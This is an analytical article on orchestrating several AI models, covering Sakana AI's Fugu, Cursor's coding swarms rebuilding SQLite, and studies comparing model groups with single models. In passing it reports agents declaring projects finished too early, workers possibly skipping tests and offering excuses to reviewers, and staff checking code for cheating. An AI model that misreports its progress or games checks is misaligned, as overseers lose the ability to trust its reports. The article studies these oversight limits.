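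The untrained models made mistakes mainly because they misjudged the workers. When GPT-5 could use all seven, it tended to ask a weaker open model to do the final check, which often spoiled the format of a correct answer, and its average fell to 60.0. A developer could fix that mistake with one more instruction, but she would first have to notice it, and the right instruction might change with the next model release. Through training, a model can learn such patterns automatically, provided there are enough tasks with answers a computer can check. Someone could work out the correct answer to the museum's price comparison, but an email to a vendor has no single correct version to check against.

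### From the research systems to Fugu

Fugu comes in two versions. The faster one, also called Fugu, builds on TRINITY, and Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor. As of June 2026, their workers included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

The faster version of Fugu keeps TRINITY's scoring layer but drops the roles, so it only chooses a model. It is therefore a router for a single request, but in a longer session it chooses again at each turn. In one programming task, Fugu had GPT-5.5 start merging two versions of a program, then switched to Opus 4.8 when the merge produced a conflict.

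Sakana AI trained this version in two stages. In the first, it ran every worker several times on each question and calculated worker j's average reward, r_j. It converted these averages into target probabilities:

p_j = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ exp(r_i / τ)

The sum covers all the workers, and τ controls how strongly the target favors the best one. If three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and τ is 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Fugu therefore learns that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which a label naming only the winner would omit.

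The second stage used TRINITY's evolutionary method on whole tasks from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, and gave a reward only for completed tasks. Some models that reason well were unreliable at editing files or responding to errors, which single questions had not revealed.

Like the Conductor, Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps, and it was trained on the same reward. Sakana AI's main addition was the ability to use tools. The software has to track which agent made each tool call so that it can return the result to that agent. It also has to control what the agents see of each other's work. When they saw everything, later agents tended to follow the first one's approach and contributed little, which the company calls "orchestration collapse". Fugu-Ultra therefore keeps the agents' tool calls separate within a workflow and shares only what the access lists allow.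 When the user's next message starts a new workflow, all the agents can see the tool calls from earlier workflows, so they don't need to repeat the same searches.

### Results and baselines

Sakana AI reports scores on eleven benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
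| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best of these three workers on seven of the eleven benchmarks, tied on one and fell slightly behind on three. The comparison is demanding because the best worker changes from one benchmark to the next. This variation is also better evidence that models specialize than Perplexity's usage figures. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by more than ten points on SWE-Bench Pro but loses by nearly four on Terminal Bench, though both involve programming.

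The faster version is less consistent. It scored ten points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, so on these figures a customer with that kind of work would have done better to send everything to Opus. If she saw only Fugu's answers, she could not tell that it was choosing the wrong model.

Sakana AI ran its own models but took most of the single-model scores from the models' makers or public leaderboards, so some of the differences may come from the test harnesses rather than orchestration. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, Sakana AI updated several software packages because old versions caused correct solutions to fail, but it took the other models' scores from an existing leaderboard. If the leaderboard used the old packages, the comparison favors Fugu. LiveCodeBench Pro is a fairer test because Sakana AI ran the single models too, and Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points there. Part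 of any lead may also come from the extra computation of running several models on one question.

The company's longer demonstrations are weaker evidence. In one, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's final error measure averaged 0.9774 over three attempts, against 0.9781 for the runner-up. The standard deviations were 0.0019 and 0.0011, so the 0.0007 difference could easily be chance. Sakana AI claims that Fugu-Ultra was also more consistent, but the runner-up's results varied less. Another demonstration tested the reading order of old Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra had a much larger lead there, 0.776 to 0.642, but the test covered only 25 pages.

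### What the user can see and change

Sakana AI deliberately gives Fugu a single-model interface so that customers can benefit from several models without designing or operating a workflow. Customers can configure the pool, for example to exclude a model or favor a provider, without retraining Fugu. But the technical report doesn't mention showing customers which workers handled a request, what instructions Fugu-Ultra gave those workers or what they returned. Customers who need this information should confirm that it's available before relying on the product.

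Fugu-Ultra already has to store much of this information, including the selected models, their subtasks and which agents may see each other's work, so that it can send tool results to the right agent. Sakana AI's case studies show why a user might want to read these records. In one, Fugu-Ultra had to set up a server for software packages. GPT-5.5 built the server and checked that it was reachable. Opus 4.8, asked to look for risks, found that the check had reached a leftover process instead of the new server. GPT-5.5 then fixed the installation. A user who received only the finished server would not learn that the first check had been wrong, and so would have no reason to test the server herself.

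Tool calls are easier to supervise than the exchanges between the models. When someone uses Fugu inside a coding harness, the harness still runs every command, whichever model requested it, so the user has the same logs, approval gates and stop button as with a single model. She needs these controls because Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra with no limit on how often its agents could act in the user's environment. However, she may not see which worker asked for a command or whether another worker advised against it.

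The interface also makes it hard to track where data goes. Suppose the museum's manager asks Fugu-Ultra to total last year's ticket sales, and a worker opens the spreadsheet. Later workflows have access to earlier tool calls, so the spreadsheet's contents could reach every model that works on her next request, even if she only asks for a polite email. As with Computer, she would have to exclude unwanted providers in advance.

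Correcting a bad assignment is harder in Fugu than in a system that runs on written instructions. Anthropic could correct its Research system by adding rules to a prompt, but customers can't edit Fugu's learned weights. They can remove a worker from the pool, but this removes it from every task, including those where it is the best choice. Adding a worker is harder still in the faster version, since its scoring layer presumably can't score a new model until Sakana AI trains it to do so.

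### Whether a learned orchestrator can give reasons

The faster version of Fugu outputs only a set of scores, with no reasons. The company could show users the scores, but a 73% score for GPT-5.5 would be difficult to interpret. After the first training stage, the score roughly reflects how well GPT-5.5 did on similar questions. The second stage then changes the weights in whatever way completes more tasks, so the score may no longer reflect that performance.

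Researchers can still look for patterns in the choices. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use TRINITY's hidden states to identify, without error, which of four benchmarks a question came from. Much of the coordinator's skill may therefore consist of recognizing the type of problem and picking a model that did well on it. If so, "this looks like a programming contest, and GPT-5 is good at those" would often be an accurate explanation. But researchers would have inferred it from many runs, and it might not apply to any particular one.

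The Conductor seems more transparent because it explains its plan before giving the three lists. Its subtasks are more reliable than its reasons for choosing a worker, since the subtasks are the actual instructions that the workers receive. The researchers identified the workers only by number so that the Conductor couldn't rely on what it had read about GPT-5 or Claude. In one example it still chose "Model 0 (Analytical)" to plan the work. Training may have taught it that this worker plans well, or it may have made up a plausible label. The reward depended only on the plan's format and the final answer, so training didn't encourage accurate explanations.

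Even the subtasks can mislead. One of the paper's examples asks whether the letters a and b appear next to each other in a string, but the first worker's printed subtask is to count the ways to transform one string into another, which is a different problem. The researchers may have mixed up two examples in the paper. If the Conductor really wrote the subtask, a person reading the plan would have caught the error at once. In another example, the Conductor asks Gemini to devise the subtasks and tells the next worker to follow them. The real plan is then in Gemini's reply, so a screen showing only the Conductor's output would omit it.

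A user can test whether an assignment mattered, without relying on any explanation, by running the same task with and without a given worker in the pool and comparing the answers. Each version has to be run several times because the results vary. For the museum's price comparison, this would show whether removing Gemini changes which vendor comes out cheapest. The test would cost several times as much as the original task, and it would not show why Fugu had chosen Gemini.

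## Cursor's coding agents: strong models plan and cheaper models carry out the work

Sakana AI's Fugu learns from trial runs which model to call. The code editor Cursor uses a simpler rule, in which an expensive model plans a program and cheaper models write it. During 2026 Cursor's researchers built a system, which they call a swarm, that runs hundreds of agents this way on one piece of software. They tried it on a web browser and then on a copy of the database engine SQLite. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, after Cursor had published these results.

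### Planners that write no code

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 Cursor post by Lin, describes a first version without planners. Agents of equal status picked tasks from a shared file, and a lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor replaced the lock, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole program.

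In a later version, a single agent had to plan, launch workers, review and merge their code, and judge when the project was finished, Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February). The agent sometimes stopped launching workers, wrote the code itself or declared the project finished too early.

In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner receives the user's whole goal and divides it into tasks. If a part is too large, the planner starts a subplanner to divide it further, and subplanners can start their own subplanners. Planners leave all coding to workers, which do no planning. Each worker takes one task, edits its own copy of the code and returns a single report, called a handoff, with its results, concerns and any departures from the task. Workers don't communicate with each other.

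This keeps each agent's context small. As a made-up example, suppose a program has 64 parts, and each takes 20,000 tokens to read, write and test. A single agent would have to process 64 × 20,000 = 1.28 million tokens and would lose much of its history. A swarm could use one root planner, eight subplanners and 64 workers, with each worker handling about 20,000 tokens. If a handoff takes 500 tokens, each subplanner reads 8 × 500 = 4,000 tokens from its workers, and the root planner reads about as much from the subplanners. The swarm uses more tokens in total than the single agent, but no agent comes near its context limit.

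In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suspected in July that the swarm can handle large projects more because of its small contexts than because its agents work in parallel. Cursor could test this by running the same planners and workers one at a time.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

According to Lin, the browser showed that the approach could work but fell far short of polished software. Cursor then returned to SQLite, which an earlier version of the swarm had struggled to build. It gave the agents the 835-page SQLite manual and told them to implement all of it in the programming language Rust. It withheld SQLite's source code, its tests, the working program and internet access. However, SQLite's code has been public for over twenty years, so the models were probably trained on it.

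Cursor graded the new database by the share of correct answers it gave on sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. Cursor never told the agents that the suite existed, and its staff looked through the code for cheating and shortcuts after each run.

Cursor tested four combinations of models in both the old and new swarms, with the same time limit for each. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are Anthropic's. The costs are The Decoder's readings of Cursor's chart, published in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

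| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

After four hours, the new runs scored between 73% and 85%, and the old runs scored between 11% and 77%. Grok 4.5 had reached 80% in the new swarm. The Fable run had the fastest reported start and passed about two-thirds of the suite within an hour. All four new runs later reached 100%.

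The finished programs differed more in length than in score. With Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually reached 100%, but the old swarm's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new swarm's had 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old swarm scored 97% with 19,013 lines, while the new one scored 100% with 4,645.

The new swarm did better with every combination of models, which is good evidence that the harness improved. But Cursor chose a task on which the old swarm had done badly, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks. The experiment is weaker evidence about which models to combine, because Lin describes one run of each combination. He also warns against reading much into exact scores at a given moment, since the agents chose their own strategies. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, an outside commentary, adds that Cursor was testing its own product and that the case for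 cheap workers favors Cursor's own model.

### How the agents got in each other's way

The two Grok runs show what had gone wrong in the old swarm. The old run made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes to a program) in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new run's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. The new run produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

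Some of the problems arose because planners without information about each other's work would build the same thing in different ways. The old Grok run ended up with 54 packages of code, including three for SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor fixed this by instructing planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two parts of the plan involved deciding the same question. The new run settled on nine packages early.

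Even planners that know about each other can disagree and keep undoing each other's changes. Software for merging files can't settle which design is right, so agents in the new swarm record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks these references. When planners contradict each other, a reconciler merges their documents, and the references carry the result to the code that depends on it.

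Workers handled merge conflicts badly, usually overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own, so a neutral agent now resolves them. This partly reverses an earlier decision. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, and Cursor had removed an "integrator" that checked and merged everyone's work because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The neutral agent causes less delay because it steps in only when changes conflict.

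Conflicts were most common in very large files. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents touched one file, which had 7,771 conflicts, while the file with the most conflicts in the new run had 47. Workers can now flag a file that has grown too big, and the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

The agents had also learned from human projects to leave a program's core code alone, even when it needed to change. Cursor now lets an agent break the core deliberately and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents that hit the errors read the comment and adapt their own parts. Cursor tested all these remedies together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

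### What dividing the labor saves

The cost of a run depends on how many tokens each kind of model uses. Let T be the total number of tokens in millions, s the planners' share of them, and p_f and p_w the average prices per million tokens for the frontier model and the worker model:

cost = T[s p_f + (1 − s) p_w]

Suppose a job uses a billion tokens (T = 1,000), 10% of them for planning, and the planner costs $5 per million tokens and the workers $0.50. The total is 1,000 × [0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5] = $950, compared with $5,000 if the frontier model does everything. Planning accounts for $500 of the $950, so even free workers would only cut the bill by about half. The pattern was similar in the Opus run, where the workers used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, leaving about $928 for the planners.

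The formula omits retries if T counts only one attempt at each task. If the cheaper workers need r attempts on average and the frontier model would succeed on its first, the cost becomes T[s p_f + r(1 − s) p_w]. In the example, the cost is $1,850 with three attempts and $5,000 with ten, at which point there is no saving. If the planner also has to plan again for each attempt, the saving disappears after just over five.

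Cost also depends on the choice of models. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, nearly 23 times as much as the Composer workers in the Opus run. The Decoder attributes this almost entirely to pricing, but most of the difference between the two runs' bills came from the number of tokens. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion, so the runs averaged about $0.72 and $0.52 per million tokens, respectively. If the GPT-5.5 run had used 2.6 billion tokens at its average price, it would have cost about $1,870.

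The planner can affect how many tokens the workers use. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but planning with it cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. The workers in the Fable run then used several times as many tokens as those in the Opus run, which made the whole run more expensive. Shorter plans may have left the workers more to figure out, but one run with each planner isn't enough to establish this.

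A moderately priced model working alone can also be cheap: Grok 4.5 cost less than Fable 5 with Composer. Mixing models saves more when the alternative is an expensive model working alone. In Cursor's solo runs, Opus 4.8 cost $5,153 and Fable 5 cost $20,057, about four and nine times as much as the corresponding mixed runs. But Cursor graded these solo runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality, so The Decoder's statement that costs differed by a factor of 15 "despite comparable results" goes beyond the evidence.

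### What a person can check at this speed

At its peak, the new swarm makes around 1,000 commits a second. A person who spent a minute on each would need almost 17 hours to review one second of work. The usual pace can be far slower. The new Grok run made roughly 1,000 commits in its first two hours, or about eight a minute. Reviewing them at that rate would still take about 16 hours, so nobody could approve every change as it was made.

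A supervisor can watch overall figures instead. The rising number of conflicts in the old Grok run was a sign of trouble, and Cursor paused the run. Judged by commits alone, it would have looked like the more productive run. For the browser project, Cursor logged every agent message, action and command output so that its researchers could replay a session. They also used Cursor's own AI to search the logs for patterns, so they relied partly on a model to find out what the agents had done.

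Inspecting the code during a run is less useful than in an ordinary project, because a person who finds broken code may not know whether it is a serious fault or something another agent is about to fix. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, the browser swarm slowed drastically because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Cursor therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors and suggested a final cleanup before release.

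Corrections are also slow to take effect. A message to the root planner would presumably change the tasks it assigns next, but workers already running would finish their old ones. Lin reported in February that the browser run needed no intervention once it started, and he left the question of how to steer the swarm for future research.

Other agents therefore do much of the checking. Cursor tried giving reviewers the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the codebase, and it also ran reviewers on different models. A reviewer that reads the transcript can notice that the worker skipped a test, but it may also be swayed by the worker's excuse. Lin found that no single type of reviewer caught everything, but that reviewers with different blind spots worked well together. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three, but if they all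 miss the same errors, 20% still get through. Lin suspects that this layered review contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, but he gives no figures for how many errors it caught.

Different reviewers may still miss the same problem if they all rely on the same specification. Cursor assumed that its browser would run at a reasonable speed, but the agents neglected speed until Cursor gave them explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Suppose the museum commissions a ticketing program from a swarm, and the manager forgets to specify that two visitors can't book the same seat. Three reviewers running on three different models could all approve a program that allows double bookings, because it meets the specification.

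An independent test suite is a stronger check, but only for what it measures. Sqllogictest compares the answers to queries, so a database could pass it and still be slow, lose data in a power cut or be easy to attack. Both Fable programs passed the suite in full, although one was more than six times as long as the other and would probably be much harder to maintain.

Most projects have no such test suite. The programmer Simon Willison called existing test suites "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI because they make the job much easier, and *Cursor Agent Swarms* similarly claims that Cursor's whole approach depends on having one. But the agents in the SQLite experiment never saw the suite, so they could still have built the database without it, though Cursor would not have known how well it worked. Cursor has published the code from the solo Opus run. Lin writes that it looks great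 at first glance but that nobody at Cursor has analyzed it in depth.

Cursor's commercial product also encourages people to judge results instead of code. According to gu-log's *Cursor CEO* (2026), Cursor has announced that its cloud agents show users "demos, not diffs", meaning videos of the agent using the finished software rather than lists of changed lines. Chief executive Michael Truell said these agents had made over a million commits in two weeks. A video can help a user decide whether the program does what she wanted, but it shows only the situations the agent recorded.

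### When a supplier withdraws its models

A product that combines other companies' models depends on those companies continuing to supply it. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

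OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted, but refused to provide any future models in the meantime, including Astra, its most advanced.

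OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, because its Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning access to models into a way to compete. Suppliers also have reason to care who owns a harness because the owner can receive everything their models write and may be training its own models.

As a partial fallback, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by buying access directly from OpenAI at standard prices, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). European law offered little help because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not when a provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*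 (2026).

The swarm could probably have continued without OpenAI, since three of the four combinations in the SQLite experiment used none of its models. But replacing a model can require new prompts. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model was unusually sensitive to how its prompts were worded and fell into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to adapt the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. Losing Anthropic would have been a bigger problem for the two mixed runs, because its models did the planning in both. Anthropic also sells a coding agent that competes with Cursor's. Composer depends less on outside suppliers, since Cursor built it on an open model, Kimi K2.5.

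OpenAI never cut off access. On 12 November it extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but Clubic notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what these protections are or why it changed its mind. Customers therefore can't tell what would lead OpenAI to threaten another cutoff.

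## Tests of whether several models do better than one

A system of several models can beat a single model for reasons that have little to do with combining them. It usually does more computation, and its harness may plan or test the work in ways that would help a single model just as much. Cursor's SQLite experiment, for example, showed that a better harness can help, but it didn't isolate the effect of mixing models. Few tests hold both the computation and the harness constant, which is necessary to measure that effect.

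### The most that combining can achieve

Suppose a system asks n models the same question, and model i answers correctly with probability p_i. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing, so

P(at least one is right) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A system that always recognized a right answer when it had one would therefore score 97.3%.

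Real systems have to choose without knowing which answer is right. Picking one of the three at random gives 70% again. A majority vote needs at least two models to be right, which has a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Voting therefore gains 8.4 of a possible 27.3 points, even when the models' errors are independent.

Correlated errors reduce the possible gain from combining models. Suppose 20% of the questions are so misleading that all three models fail, and on the rest each model fails independently one time in eight. Each model still scores 70% (0.8 × 0.875), but at least one is right on only 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³) = 79.8% of the questions, and a majority vote scores 76.6%. In the museum's price comparison, if a vendor's page leaves the booking fee out of the advertised price, three models from three companies may all leave it out too.

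Voting can reduce accuracy when the models are unequal. If one model scores 90% and two others each score 70%, with independent errors, a majority vote is right 0.9 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.1 × 0.7² = 86.8% of the time, so using the strongest model alone would be more accurate.

### How often models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This similarity can reduce the benefit of a layer that combines only the best models.

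The possible gain from combining models depends on how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β and points out that no system that picks one of its models' answers can score above 1 − β. Developers usually report correlations between pairs of models, but these don't determine β. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and no pair's errors are correlated, all three could fail together on between 0% and 25% of questions. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

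Choosing the right model for each question could still have raised scores by up to 12 points on a hard general-knowledge test, where the best of 15 models scored 85.0% and at least one was right on 97.0% of questions. Chen then trained several routers on an easier mix of questions, where the best model scored 92.3% and at least one was right on 96.7%. The routers closed almost none of that gap. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best model overall. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which strong model will get it right.

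Voting has done no better than the best single model in two specialized fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, twelve models together scored 88.0%, while the best one scored 88.3% and cost less than a tenth as much. The best committee of four scored 1.1 points higher than the best single model at 3.1 times the price, but the researchers could identify that committee only after the test.

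*Wavering Oracles* (2026) converts the correlation between models' errors into an effective number of independent models. Seven models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.285 are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58 independent ones. In one test, a method that adjudicated disagreements scored 6 points higher than voting, closing 36% of the gap to the best achievable score.

### Four frontier models that vote

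In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let four models see and respond to one another's answers. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and any new answer restarted the voting. The model whose answer won then wrote the final version, using all the models' answers and comments. The researchers tested the system on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), on following detailed instructions (IFEval) and on reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries (MuSR).

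| System | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| All four together | 87.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |

The group's lead over Gemini on GPQA-Diamond was three questions out of 198. The group did not differ significantly from the best single model on any of the three tests. It came close to the top on every test, which is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model suits their task. But GPT-5 alone averaged 80.5 across the tests, against 81.2 for the group.

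At least one of the four models had the right answer on 95.5% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, so the group lost 8.1 points by choosing wrong answers over right ones. On a question about how many stars a telescope's instrument could detect, only Claude, the weakest model overall, gave the right answer, because it accounted for one star being bright enough to overwhelm the detector. The group chose Gemini's wrong answer, citing its thorough reasoning.

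The voting rules also affected the results. When the models could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for itself more often, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Models that follow the first vote add little information of their own, so four votes for an answer may be weaker evidence than they appear to a person reading the trace.

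The group produced several answers and held rounds of voting on each question, while the baselines were the four models working independently. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have matched the group if it had made several attempts and chosen among them.

### Giving one agent the same computation

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and groups of agents the same total limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use all the tokens in one call, while the agents in a group had to share them. They tested four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models) on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

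| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Planner, then steps in sequence | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Independent attempts and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

A single agent had the best average score with a budget of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, three of the group designs scored nearly as well, though they used more of their budget. Tran and Kiela set aside the 100-token results because that budget is too small for useful reasoning. They also warn that Gemini's budget setting is imprecise, since the model's visible reasoning often stops well short of the limit.

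They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C for one another. Because M is derived from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages, but real agents don't make perfect use of long or confusing material. The sequence of agents did better than the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, but the single agent stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences.

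The theorem doesn't rule out gains from mixing models. A second model trained on different data can add knowledge that isn't in C, and so can a subagent that opens a new web page. Tran and Kiela tested short factual questions with one model at a time, so their results are evidence against splitting such questions among copies of one model, but not against Perplexity's kind of orchestration.

Their error analysis is also a reason for caution about the 95.5% in the four-model study. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and the sequence of agents answered 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. Since running a single model in two ways also produces a gap between the best achievable result and the actual one, such a gap does not prove that models from different companies complement each other.

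### A manager with a shared ledger

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested whether a cheap model in a good harness could replace an expensive one without it. They deliberately used more tokens and made no equal-token comparison. In the harness, a manager writes a plan and a list of tasks, and the first worker notes possible approaches and pitfalls. The manager then assigns one task at a time, each to a fresh copy of the same model. Workers share a ledger, a set of files containing the plan, the notes and the current program. Each worker updates the ledger before it finishes, and workers never talk to one another. Where possible, the harness runs the program on the problem's sample tests and reports any failures to the manager. This continues for up to ten rounds.

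The researchers ran each system five times on 100 recent, hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the set of competitive programming problems that Sakana AI also used. Costs are for one pass through all 100 problems.

| Model | Single call | With manager | Cost, single call | Cost, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
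| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | Not tested | $61.11 | Not tested |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager matched Fable 5 at about 9% of the cost. It scored 2.6 points higher, but that difference could be chance. Fable 5 might also have improved with a manager. Opus 5 rose from 88% to 95% with one, in a single run on an earlier version of the harness.

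After reading transcripts, Gao and colleagues credited the gains to dividing up the problem and keeping notes between calls. But 5.6 points of Qwen3.8-27B's 25.6-point gain came from cases where a single call produced no program at all. This happened in 35 of 500 single calls, and the managed version solved 28 of those cases. The model's single calls often reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, and in one run with a higher limit it repeated the same sentence 7,743 times. The manager also received test results for 73 of the 100 problems, while the single call received none. A single agent that could run the same tests and try again would have been a stronger baseline.

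The manager didn't always help. Kimi K3 scored 86% with and without it when reasoning was on. An older Qwen model did worse with a manager when reasoning was off. On one problem, the planning stage rejected a good method as too error-prone and chose a slower one.

Such comparisons can depend heavily on how answers are graded. LiveCodeBench's grader rejected correct programs that read their input in a certain way, and it accepted only one answer to some problems that have several. Correcting both faults raised Terra's score with a manager from 72.6% to 88.0%, and increased the manager's apparent benefit for Terra from 2.8 points to 7.2.

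### Separating the harness from the mix of models

Every GVS5H run used a single model, so the gains come from the harness and the extra computation. To show that mixing models helps, a mixed system should therefore beat the same harness with the system's best model in every position. Sakana AI's researchers made this comparison with the Conductor and found that mixing helped in science but not in mathematics.

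Another way to measure the effect of the harness is to change it while keeping the model fixed. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, from November 2026, reports 27,280 runs, with four attempts at each combination of 22 harness configurations, five models and 62 command-line tasks. The results need independent confirmation because two vendors ran the evaluation. Runta supplied the agents' environments, and Baseten hosted the models.

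The harnesses passed between 50.6% and 61.9% of the tasks, averaged over the five models. Costs varied more, with the most expensive harness costing between 1.8 and 5 times as much per task as the cheapest, depending on the model. Which harness was the best value also depended on the model. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, had the lowest cost per task with GLM-5.3 but ranked 16th with Kimi K3. When Runta redrew the sample of tasks 4,000 times, Codex remained the best value with GLM-5.3 in 99.6% of the draws, but the best-value harness with Kimi K3 remained so in only 25%.

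In a statistical breakdown of the costs, the model accounts for 92.8% of the variation and the harness for 2.3%. The models' list prices differ by a factor of 20 or more, which dominates any measure of cost, so the harness's small share doesn't mean that harnesses hardly matter. The remaining 4.9% reflects how well particular harnesses and models suit each other, plus chance. An orchestration layer that runs five companies' models in one harness will probably suit some of them badly.

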